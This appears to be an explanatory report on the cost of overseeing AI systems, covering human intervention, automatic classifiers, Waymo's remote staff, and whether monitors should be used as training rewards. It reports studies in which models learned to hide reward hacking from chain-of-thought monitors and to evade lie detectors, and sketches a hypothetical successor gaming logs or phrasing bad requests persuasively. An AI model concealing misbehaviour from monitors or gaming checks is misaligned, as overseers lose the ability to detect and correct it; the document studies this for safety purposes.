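The 2017 study *Trial without Error* measured how much human time it takes to give permission at run time. A person watched an AI agent learn simple Atari games and blocked any move that would lead to a chosen "catastrophe". In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. After about four hours, a program trained to imitate the person's decisions took over the blocking, so the person's time was needed only at the start.

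Saunders and colleagues calculated the human time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the program must see to learn from, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe. In Pong, this came to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours.

The ratio ρ was low because the untrained agent kept attempting the forbidden move. Once it had learned to avoid the move, ρ rose to about 100,000. Starting with such an agent would have required 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds of watching, or about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a harder game in which the dangerous ledges are spread across many rooms, the researchers estimated at least a year.

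A safer system therefore takes more review time to learn from. If ten of the successor's 100,000 daily decisions are bad, ρ, the number of decisions reviewed for each bad one, is 10,000. At three minutes per decision, finding 120 bad ones by reading every decision would take 60,000 hours. Under the company's rule, the supervisor receives 1,000 referrals a day, of which eight are bad. This lowers ρ to 125 and the time to 750 hours, or 15 days of reviews. But the examples would include only the kinds of bad decision that the rule refers and the supervisor recognises.

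The imitating program prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, the final version reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version had failed after 16 million frames, when the agent found a way to die that the program didn't recognise. Dying let the agent replay an easy level and score more points. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training examples and retrained the program, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. This supports Christiano's view that a little human time in the right place can achieve a lot, although the researchers only knew where to look after the program had failed.

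Robotics researchers have since tried to reduce the human time further. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a second AI agent that learns when to take over from a robot in training, what to do instead and when to return control. Most earlier systems relied on a person to do all of this, and a person can still intervene in the new system.

### The price of automatic checks

Automatic checks on a working system now need much less computing than they once did. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to stop its AI model Claude from helping people with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first prototype needed a great deal of extra computing and refused too many requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures for the next two versions.

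| Version | Extra computing | Refusals of harmless queries |
|---|---|---|
| Updated first generation | 23.7% | 0.38% |
| Next generation | About 1% | 0.05% |

Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a first stage called a linear probe, which applies a simple formula to numbers that the model already computes as it writes. They estimate that such a probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 calculations for each token, or fragment of text. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. In a month of testing on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a more expensive classifier. The average cost of checking an exchange is then roughly

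probe cost + 0.055 × classifier cost.

The first stage has to be very cheap to run because it reads all the traffic. In an earlier two-stage design without a probe, only about 10% of the traffic reached the second stage, and the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total cost.

If the company spends $10,000 a day on computing for the successor, the older overhead would add $2,370 and the newer one about $100. Refusals could cost more than this overhead. A classifier would wrongly stop about 380 of the successor's decisions a day at the older rate and about 50 at the newer rate. If each mistake takes an employee ten minutes to sort out, employees would spend about 63 hours a day on these mistakes at the older rate and about 8 at the newer.

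The company may not get such good results, because a question about nerve gas can be easier to recognise than a deletion the user didn't want. Anthropic's reviewer for coding agents still blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. A linear probe also needs access to the model's internal activity, which the company may not have if it rents the successor from a developer.

Keeping records also costs money. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) considers a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. The paper argues that storing and processing every reasoning step, tool use and exchange between agents would be impractically expensive. The records are also spread among organisations that don't share them. Training supervision needs records too, and the company's 20,000 lives contain as many decisions as 200 days of deployment.

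People then have to review the alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen report that computer security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of those in security operations centres experience burnout. If an automatic reviewer raised 400 false alarms a day at the company, checking them at three minutes each would take 20 hours. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend keeping less detailed records and concentrating monitoring on high-risk work. The company would then watch deletions closely and server restarts lightly, but a dangerous sequence of harmless-looking steps could be harder to reconstruct.

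### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a real case where one company pays for both forms. In the early years, a person sat in every car. Evans, in *Safe RL + Human Intervention*, estimates that Google's cars drove 3 million miles on public roads in about 100,000 hours, an average of 30 miles an hour. The cars went 1,244 miles between interventions in 2015 and 5,128 in 2016. At 30 miles an hour, a person in 2016 watched about 170 hours of driving for each intervention.

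Google's project became Waymo, which now does far more of its driving in simulation. In February, Waymo (2026) reported nearly 200 million real miles without a driver and billions of simulated ones. Its simulator can produce events too rare to collect on the road, such as a tornado or an elephant in the street. It can also replay a real drive to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way.

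Ten billion miles of driving at 30 miles an hour would take more than 300 million hours, which is more than any group of people could watch. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an automated critic that looks for bad driving in simulation and on the road, leaving engineers to study the most complex cases. A separate AI system in each car also checks every path the car plans to take and can block a dangerous one, so most of this run-time supervision uses computing instead of staff.

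People still help the cars remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week. The workers respond when a car requests information, rather than watching the cars continuously, and the car can reject their advice.

Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Driving four million miles takes about 133,000 hours at the old average speed, so each hour of driving uses about five minutes of remote staff time, compared with a full hour when someone sat in every car. The estimate is rough, because the average speed has probably changed and the workers' time includes waiting for requests and handling emergencies.

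The public can't work out what share of decisions cars refer to remote workers, which is one of the most important inputs in the cost model. Seven driverless car companies, including Waymo, refused to say how often remote workers intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. The report also describes a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

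Waymo's spending on both forms did not prevent the events that led to its freeway pause in November 2026. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides everywhere else, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo said the construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

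The company had already spent money trying to correct this kind of failure. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped freeway service in May after similar incidents, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026), the California Department of Motor Vehicles noted that the November incidents came after those corrections. In the cost model, a company pays for training supervision once per successor, but each failed correction requires more simulation, more judging and another release.

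Lost business adds to the cost. Koopman points out in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that freeways matter most for airport trips, which he calls a "huge fraction" of the value Waymo could gain. While commercial rides are suspended, Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so each test car again needs a person's full attention, as Google's cars did ten years ago.

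## Whether one judgement can serve as both reward and check

Waymo pays for both simulation and remote staff, and leading AI developers also combine training with monitoring at run time. Using the same judgement as a reward during training and as a check afterwards might save money, but passing the check would then be weaker evidence that the successor behaves well, because training changes the successor until it satisfies that judgement.

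Suppose the supervisor gives high scores to simulated lives whose logs show the line "second copy verified" before every deletion. Training will make that line more common, either because the successor learns to look for a second copy or because it learns to write the line. An auditor who later searches the live logs for the line will find it in both cases, and so can't tell from the line which one the successor learned. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

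### Discarding failures or training them away

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an overview of the dispute, recounts an example by Matt MacDermott. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) Developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned model, one that really pursues what they intend, but only 10% of attempts produce one. They also have a test that correctly identifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. In 1,000 attempts, the results would be as follows.

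| | Pass the test | Fail the test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 aligned models | 90 | 10 |
| 900 misaligned models | 90 | 810 |

If the developers discard every model that fails and try again until one passes, the model they keep has a 50% chance (90/180) of being aligned. Since 180 attempts in 1,000 pass, they need about 5.6 attempts on average (1,000/180). If each attempt took 10,000 hours of supervision, getting one passing model would take about 56,000 hours.

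The developers could instead penalise the model during training whenever it fails the test. MacDermott assumes that any misaligned model that fails could pass after a small change to its weights, while remaining misaligned. Training would probably find that change, so nearly every model would pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would stay at about 10%. Unlike the 50%, which follows arithmetically from the assumptions, the 10% depends on a prediction about what training would do.

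The 50% also depends on the attempts being independent. The same group of people may think of all the ideas, so the attempts could succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If one attempt fails and the next passes, the chance is 10%, and after two failures it is about 1%, because each failure is evidence that none of the ideas work. Developers who keep trying until a model passes would end up with an aligned one only 10% of the time, the same as if they had never tested.

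The quality of the test matters too. If 1% of attempts produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, discarding the models that fail raises the chance of getting an aligned one to only 2%. Two independent tests as good as MacDermott's would raise his 10% to 90%, but would take about 11 attempts.

Developers also use what failed to choose their next idea, so repeated testing gradually fits the models to the test as well. This happens much more slowly than in training, because a few dozen results give developers far less information than millions of scored runs give a training algorithm.

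### Whether some training on the test is worthwhile

Critics of MacDermott's conclusion point out that training on a test can also produce more aligned models in the first place. The odds that a passing model is aligned are

odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

In the example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so a model that passes has even odds of being aligned. Training on the test pushes the ratio towards 1, so that passing is no longer evidence of alignment, but it may also improve the odds before the test. If training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developers would do better than the 50% they get by discarding failures, and would need only one attempt, but they would do worse if it raised the share only to 20%. A test may be most useful for training early on, when the model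 isn't yet capable enough to evade it and any good habits it learns may last.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a related argument from Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models. He argues that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Developers usually accept training on a model's behaviour and object to training on its written reasoning, but Nanda sees no fundamental reason why behaviour should be acceptable and internal activity forbidden. He thinks the answer depends on facts that researchers don't yet know.

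Bronson Schoen replies that developers need a held-out detector, one that played no part in training. If they train on behaviour, they can still read the reasoning, and if they train on that too, they can still examine the internal activity. If they train on the internal activity and the bad behaviour disappears, they may have no way left to tell whether the model is hiding it. Schoen also expects developers to use any profitable method until someone proves that it causes models to hide bad behaviour, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answers that developers can examine internal activity in many ways, and that training against one may leave the others working.

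Others set different limits on what to use in training. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects even to training on people's ratings of behaviour, because this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. The blogger thezvi would allow training on what a model produces, but never on how the model arrived at it. The overview favours using some stand-ins in training and saving others for evaluation.

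### What happens to written reasoning

The clearest evidence so far comes from models' written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs, but that researchers worry changes in training could undermine this monitoring.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found plans to cheat in its reasoning. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the model learned to cheat without making this obvious in its reasoning. The researchers had hidden the model's actions from the monitor to study the effect on reasoning alone. Josh Levy, commenting on the study, argued that this made hiding its intention to cheat the model's easiest way to avoid the penalty, and that honest work might have been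 easier than concealment if the monitor had also seen the actions.

Google found a similar effect when it analysed a small training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open talk of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61% during training, while signs of hacking in the finished work rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

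If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, with unmentioned hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and openly mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. A supervisor who counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while unmentioned hacks quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

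Accidental cases have been harder to interpret. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that Anthropic exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident. OpenAI also found that some of its graders had seen reasoning they shouldn't have. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of training runs. OpenAI found no measurable effect on the grader's rewards, and its measure of how well a monitor could read the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant.

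Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion that the damage was probably small, but explains what OpenAI's evidence could miss. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every 1,000 affected runs, and the grader marked down only those. They would account for 15 in every million training runs, too few to change either measurement, but the model might still learn not to mention the goal. Redwood Research tentatively put the chance of something like this at 3%. The model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful plan when the model acted on one, but its developers would have lost an early warning.

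The review also points out that rewarding only a model's final answers can change its reasoning. Later models may pick up the same problem if developers train them on an earlier model's output. The company could therefore weaken a check it never deliberately used as a reward.

Researchers still can't say how much pressure a given check can withstand. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could eventually replace some of the guesswork about accidents like these.

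### When training on a detector produced honesty

Training a model on a lie detector's judgements can teach it either to be honest or to evade the detector. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies when each happens. Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 short scenarios in which a model could answer truthfully or lie. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently.

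The researchers trained a lie detector on the model's internal activity, using 5% of the scenarios. They then simulated reviewers who preferred a lie to the truth unless the detector exposed it. A truthful answer was worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share d of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

2 × (1 − d) − 1 × d = 2 − 3d.

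This is more than the 1 point for honesty only if d is less than a third. By this calculation, a detector that catches 57% of lies should be good enough, but the results were very different.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught before training | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The average was misleading because the model could learn which lies the detector missed. GRPO, a training method that compares several attempts at the same task, let it find these lies by trying different answers. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, models trained with GRPO usually lied in over 85% of their answers. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model on a fixed set of paired answers, so the model never tries out its own. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic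 levels of detection.

Cundy and Gleave also varied how closely training kept the model to an honest earlier version. GRPO maximises

reward − β × (difference from the earlier version),

where a larger β keeps the model closer. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as β increased. When β was below 0.05, around 90% of answers were undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 90%, β mattered much less.

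These results suggest that the company could safely use a very accurate detector as a reward if it also limited how far the successor could explore and drift. These conditions are demanding for a successor that must learn new skills. Cundy and Gleave used small models that earlier training had made fairly honest, and they tested only one set of scenarios. They don't know whether the results hold for much larger models. Detectors tend to work better on larger models, but those models may also need fewer examples to learn to evade detection. Developers also now train reasoning models with lower and lower values of β.

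Using several detectors may help. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment that trained a model to hide flaws in code from monitors. When the model trained against only one monitor, it learned to use its reasoning to get past it, whether that monitor saw only the code or the reasoning as well. When it trained against both monitors, it could no longer use its reasoning to do better without alerting the one that read the reasoning.

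It also matters whether the rest of the reward still favours the bad behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues, whose work the same overview quotes, divide the reward into a part for the final output and a part for the written reasoning. They found that the reasoning becomes less informative when the two conflict. For example, if the company rewards its successor for freeing disk space and penalises it for writing "I haven't checked for a second copy", the successor can earn the reward and avoid the penalty by deleting the backup without writing the sentence. If careless deletions also forfeited the disk-space reward, the successor would have less reason to hide them. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that rewards for reasoning would do no harm if unrelated to the reward for the output, as a reward for clear writing might be.

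Developers can also strengthen a check before training that might weaken it. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) first taught models to admit when a hint had influenced their answer. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. Afterwards, undetected hacks made up 6% of the responses, compared with 88% for models without the initial training. The models with that training acknowledged the influence of hints up to 94% of the time. This made cheating easier to detect, but a supervisor would still need to address the cheating itself, and penalising the admissions could undo the benefit.

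### Refusals that become rewards

Under run-time supervision, the successor learns nothing from a refusal. Continued training could fix this weakness. The company could turn each day's answers into rewards and retrain the successor every night. Christiano's argument about low-stakes decisions requires this kind of retraining.

The supervisor's answers would need checking before they were used for training. In the earlier example, the supervisor made about 7 correct refusals and 20 mistaken ones a day. Training on all 27 would discourage more harmless requests than harmful ones. Investigating them at ten minutes each would take four and a half hours a day.

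Even if the refusals were accurate, the company would find it harder to tell whether the successor was improving. If correct refusals fell from about 7 a day to 0.8 after three months of retraining, two very different changes could explain the drop.

| | Bad requests a day | Share refused | Bad requests approved a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 8 | 90% | 0.8 |
| The successor makes fewer bad requests | 0.9 | 90% | 0.09 |
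| The successor words bad requests more persuasively | 8 | 10% | 7.2 |

The supervisor would see the same number of refusals in both cases, so a company that relaxes permission as the record improves would give the successor more freedom either way. Planted requests wouldn't help much, because engineers write them and the change is in the successor's own wording.

A separate team could tell whether the successor had really improved or only become more persuasive by investigating 100 approved requests a day, using facts that the supervisor had no time to look up. The team would find about five bad approvals a week if the successor had only become more persuasive, but one every three or four months if it had really improved. This works only if the company doesn't also use the team's findings as rewards.

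Retraining may also favour actions that the referral rule doesn't cover, such as changing the backup software's settings instead of asking to delete a file. A refusal can lower the successor's reward only if the decision reaches the supervisor. The company would therefore also have to sample decisions that weren't referred.

Nightly retraining also replaces the successor that the engineers tested, so the limit of 1.5 failures per 10,000 lives no longer strictly applies. Each nightly version works for a single day, equivalent to 100 simulated lives, and a day without failures limits its failure rate only to about 3%. Evidence about earlier versions still counts if each update changes the successor little, but the engineers would have to check that.

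The company could run an automatic test on every new version, as Cursor does before it releases an update to Composer. Suppose 1% of updates introduce a serious fault and the test misses 10% of those. With nightly updates, the company would have about a 31% chance of releasing at least one faulty version in a year. With weekly updates, the chance would be about 5% if the larger updates were no riskier, but the successor would repeat each mistake for longer before retraining corrected it.

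Researchers disagree about where years of such learning would lead. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a system that keeps learning from success at its tasks to lose the good character its original training gave it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes repeating the character training during this learning. Byrnes objects that methods relying on the system's own understanding of words such as "honest" may stop working as its weights drift from their original values. A separate judge with fixed weights wouldn't drift, but strong training against it would teach the system to exploit it, much as the Atari agent exploited its frozen reward model. Weak training might eventually fail to correct the system's drift. The overview treats these objections as serious but suggests that drift and correction could form a stable cycle, especially with several different judges.

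### Dividing judgements between the two uses

The company can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance which judgements will never become rewards. It can divide the judgements in several ways.

| What the company keeps out of training | What this can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of the referrals | Lessons that don't carry over to new cases | Anything that fools the supervisor in every case |
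| A different supervisor or detector | Faults that the training supervisor can't see | Faults that neither can see |
| A new detector, built after training | Evasion of the old detector | Faults that training has hidden from both |
| Later results, such as the annual audit | Harm that nobody predicted | Harm that hasn't yet appeared |

Holding back cases is easy but gives the least protection. If the successor learns that the supervisor approves any deletion described as routine, the same supervisor will approve those deletions in the held-back cases too. A different supervisor gives more protection, as long as it makes different mistakes.

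Suppose two supervisors each catch 80 of 100 kinds of bad behaviour, and training against one removes everything it catches, leaving the 20 kinds it misses. If the two supervisors' mistakes are independent, the other supervisor, which was held back from training, will catch 16 of those 20. If both miss 15 of the 20, it will catch only 5, and its success rate on what remains falls from 80% to 25%. Anthropic's human testers did worse on the dangerous commands that the AI reviewer missed, which shows a similar overlap without any such training. The company should therefore hold back the supervisor that catches the most of what the training supervisor misses, even if another has a better overall record.

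Nanda suggests a similar division for detectors that read a model's internal activity. Developers could train against a detector that stays fixed, then build a new one to check the result. He is more worried about retraining the detector every hundred steps or so. That would probably make it a better training signal, but it could also teach the model to represent things in ways that no such detector can easily read. Cundy and Gleave likewise recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training.

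When a held-back check finds a fault, developers must decide how to use the finding. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes Google's policy, which is to use signals from its monitors to make training environments harder to exploit but avoid using them as a training signal. Repairing an environment removes the reward for every hack that relied on the flaw, including those the model never mentions, whereas penalising the model for what a monitor finds affects only the hacks the monitor can see.

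*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests another indirect response. An AI judge describes the misbehaviour in general terms, and developers turn the description into a principle and train the model to follow it. The overview predicts that this would cause less hiding than a simple penalty. It recommends more caution about discarding bad runs and training a new model on the rest, because MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model trained this way still cheated and became misaligned.

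These divisions also have to hold when people make mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI both accidentally exposed written reasoning to graders, and OpenAI found its cases only after building a system to scan for them. The company's training software should have no access to the auditors' findings. But if engineers read those findings every week and adjusted the scoring rules in response, they would still be using the audit as a slow kind of reward. After using an audit to correct the successor, they need new cases, and preferably new auditors, to test whether the correction worked.
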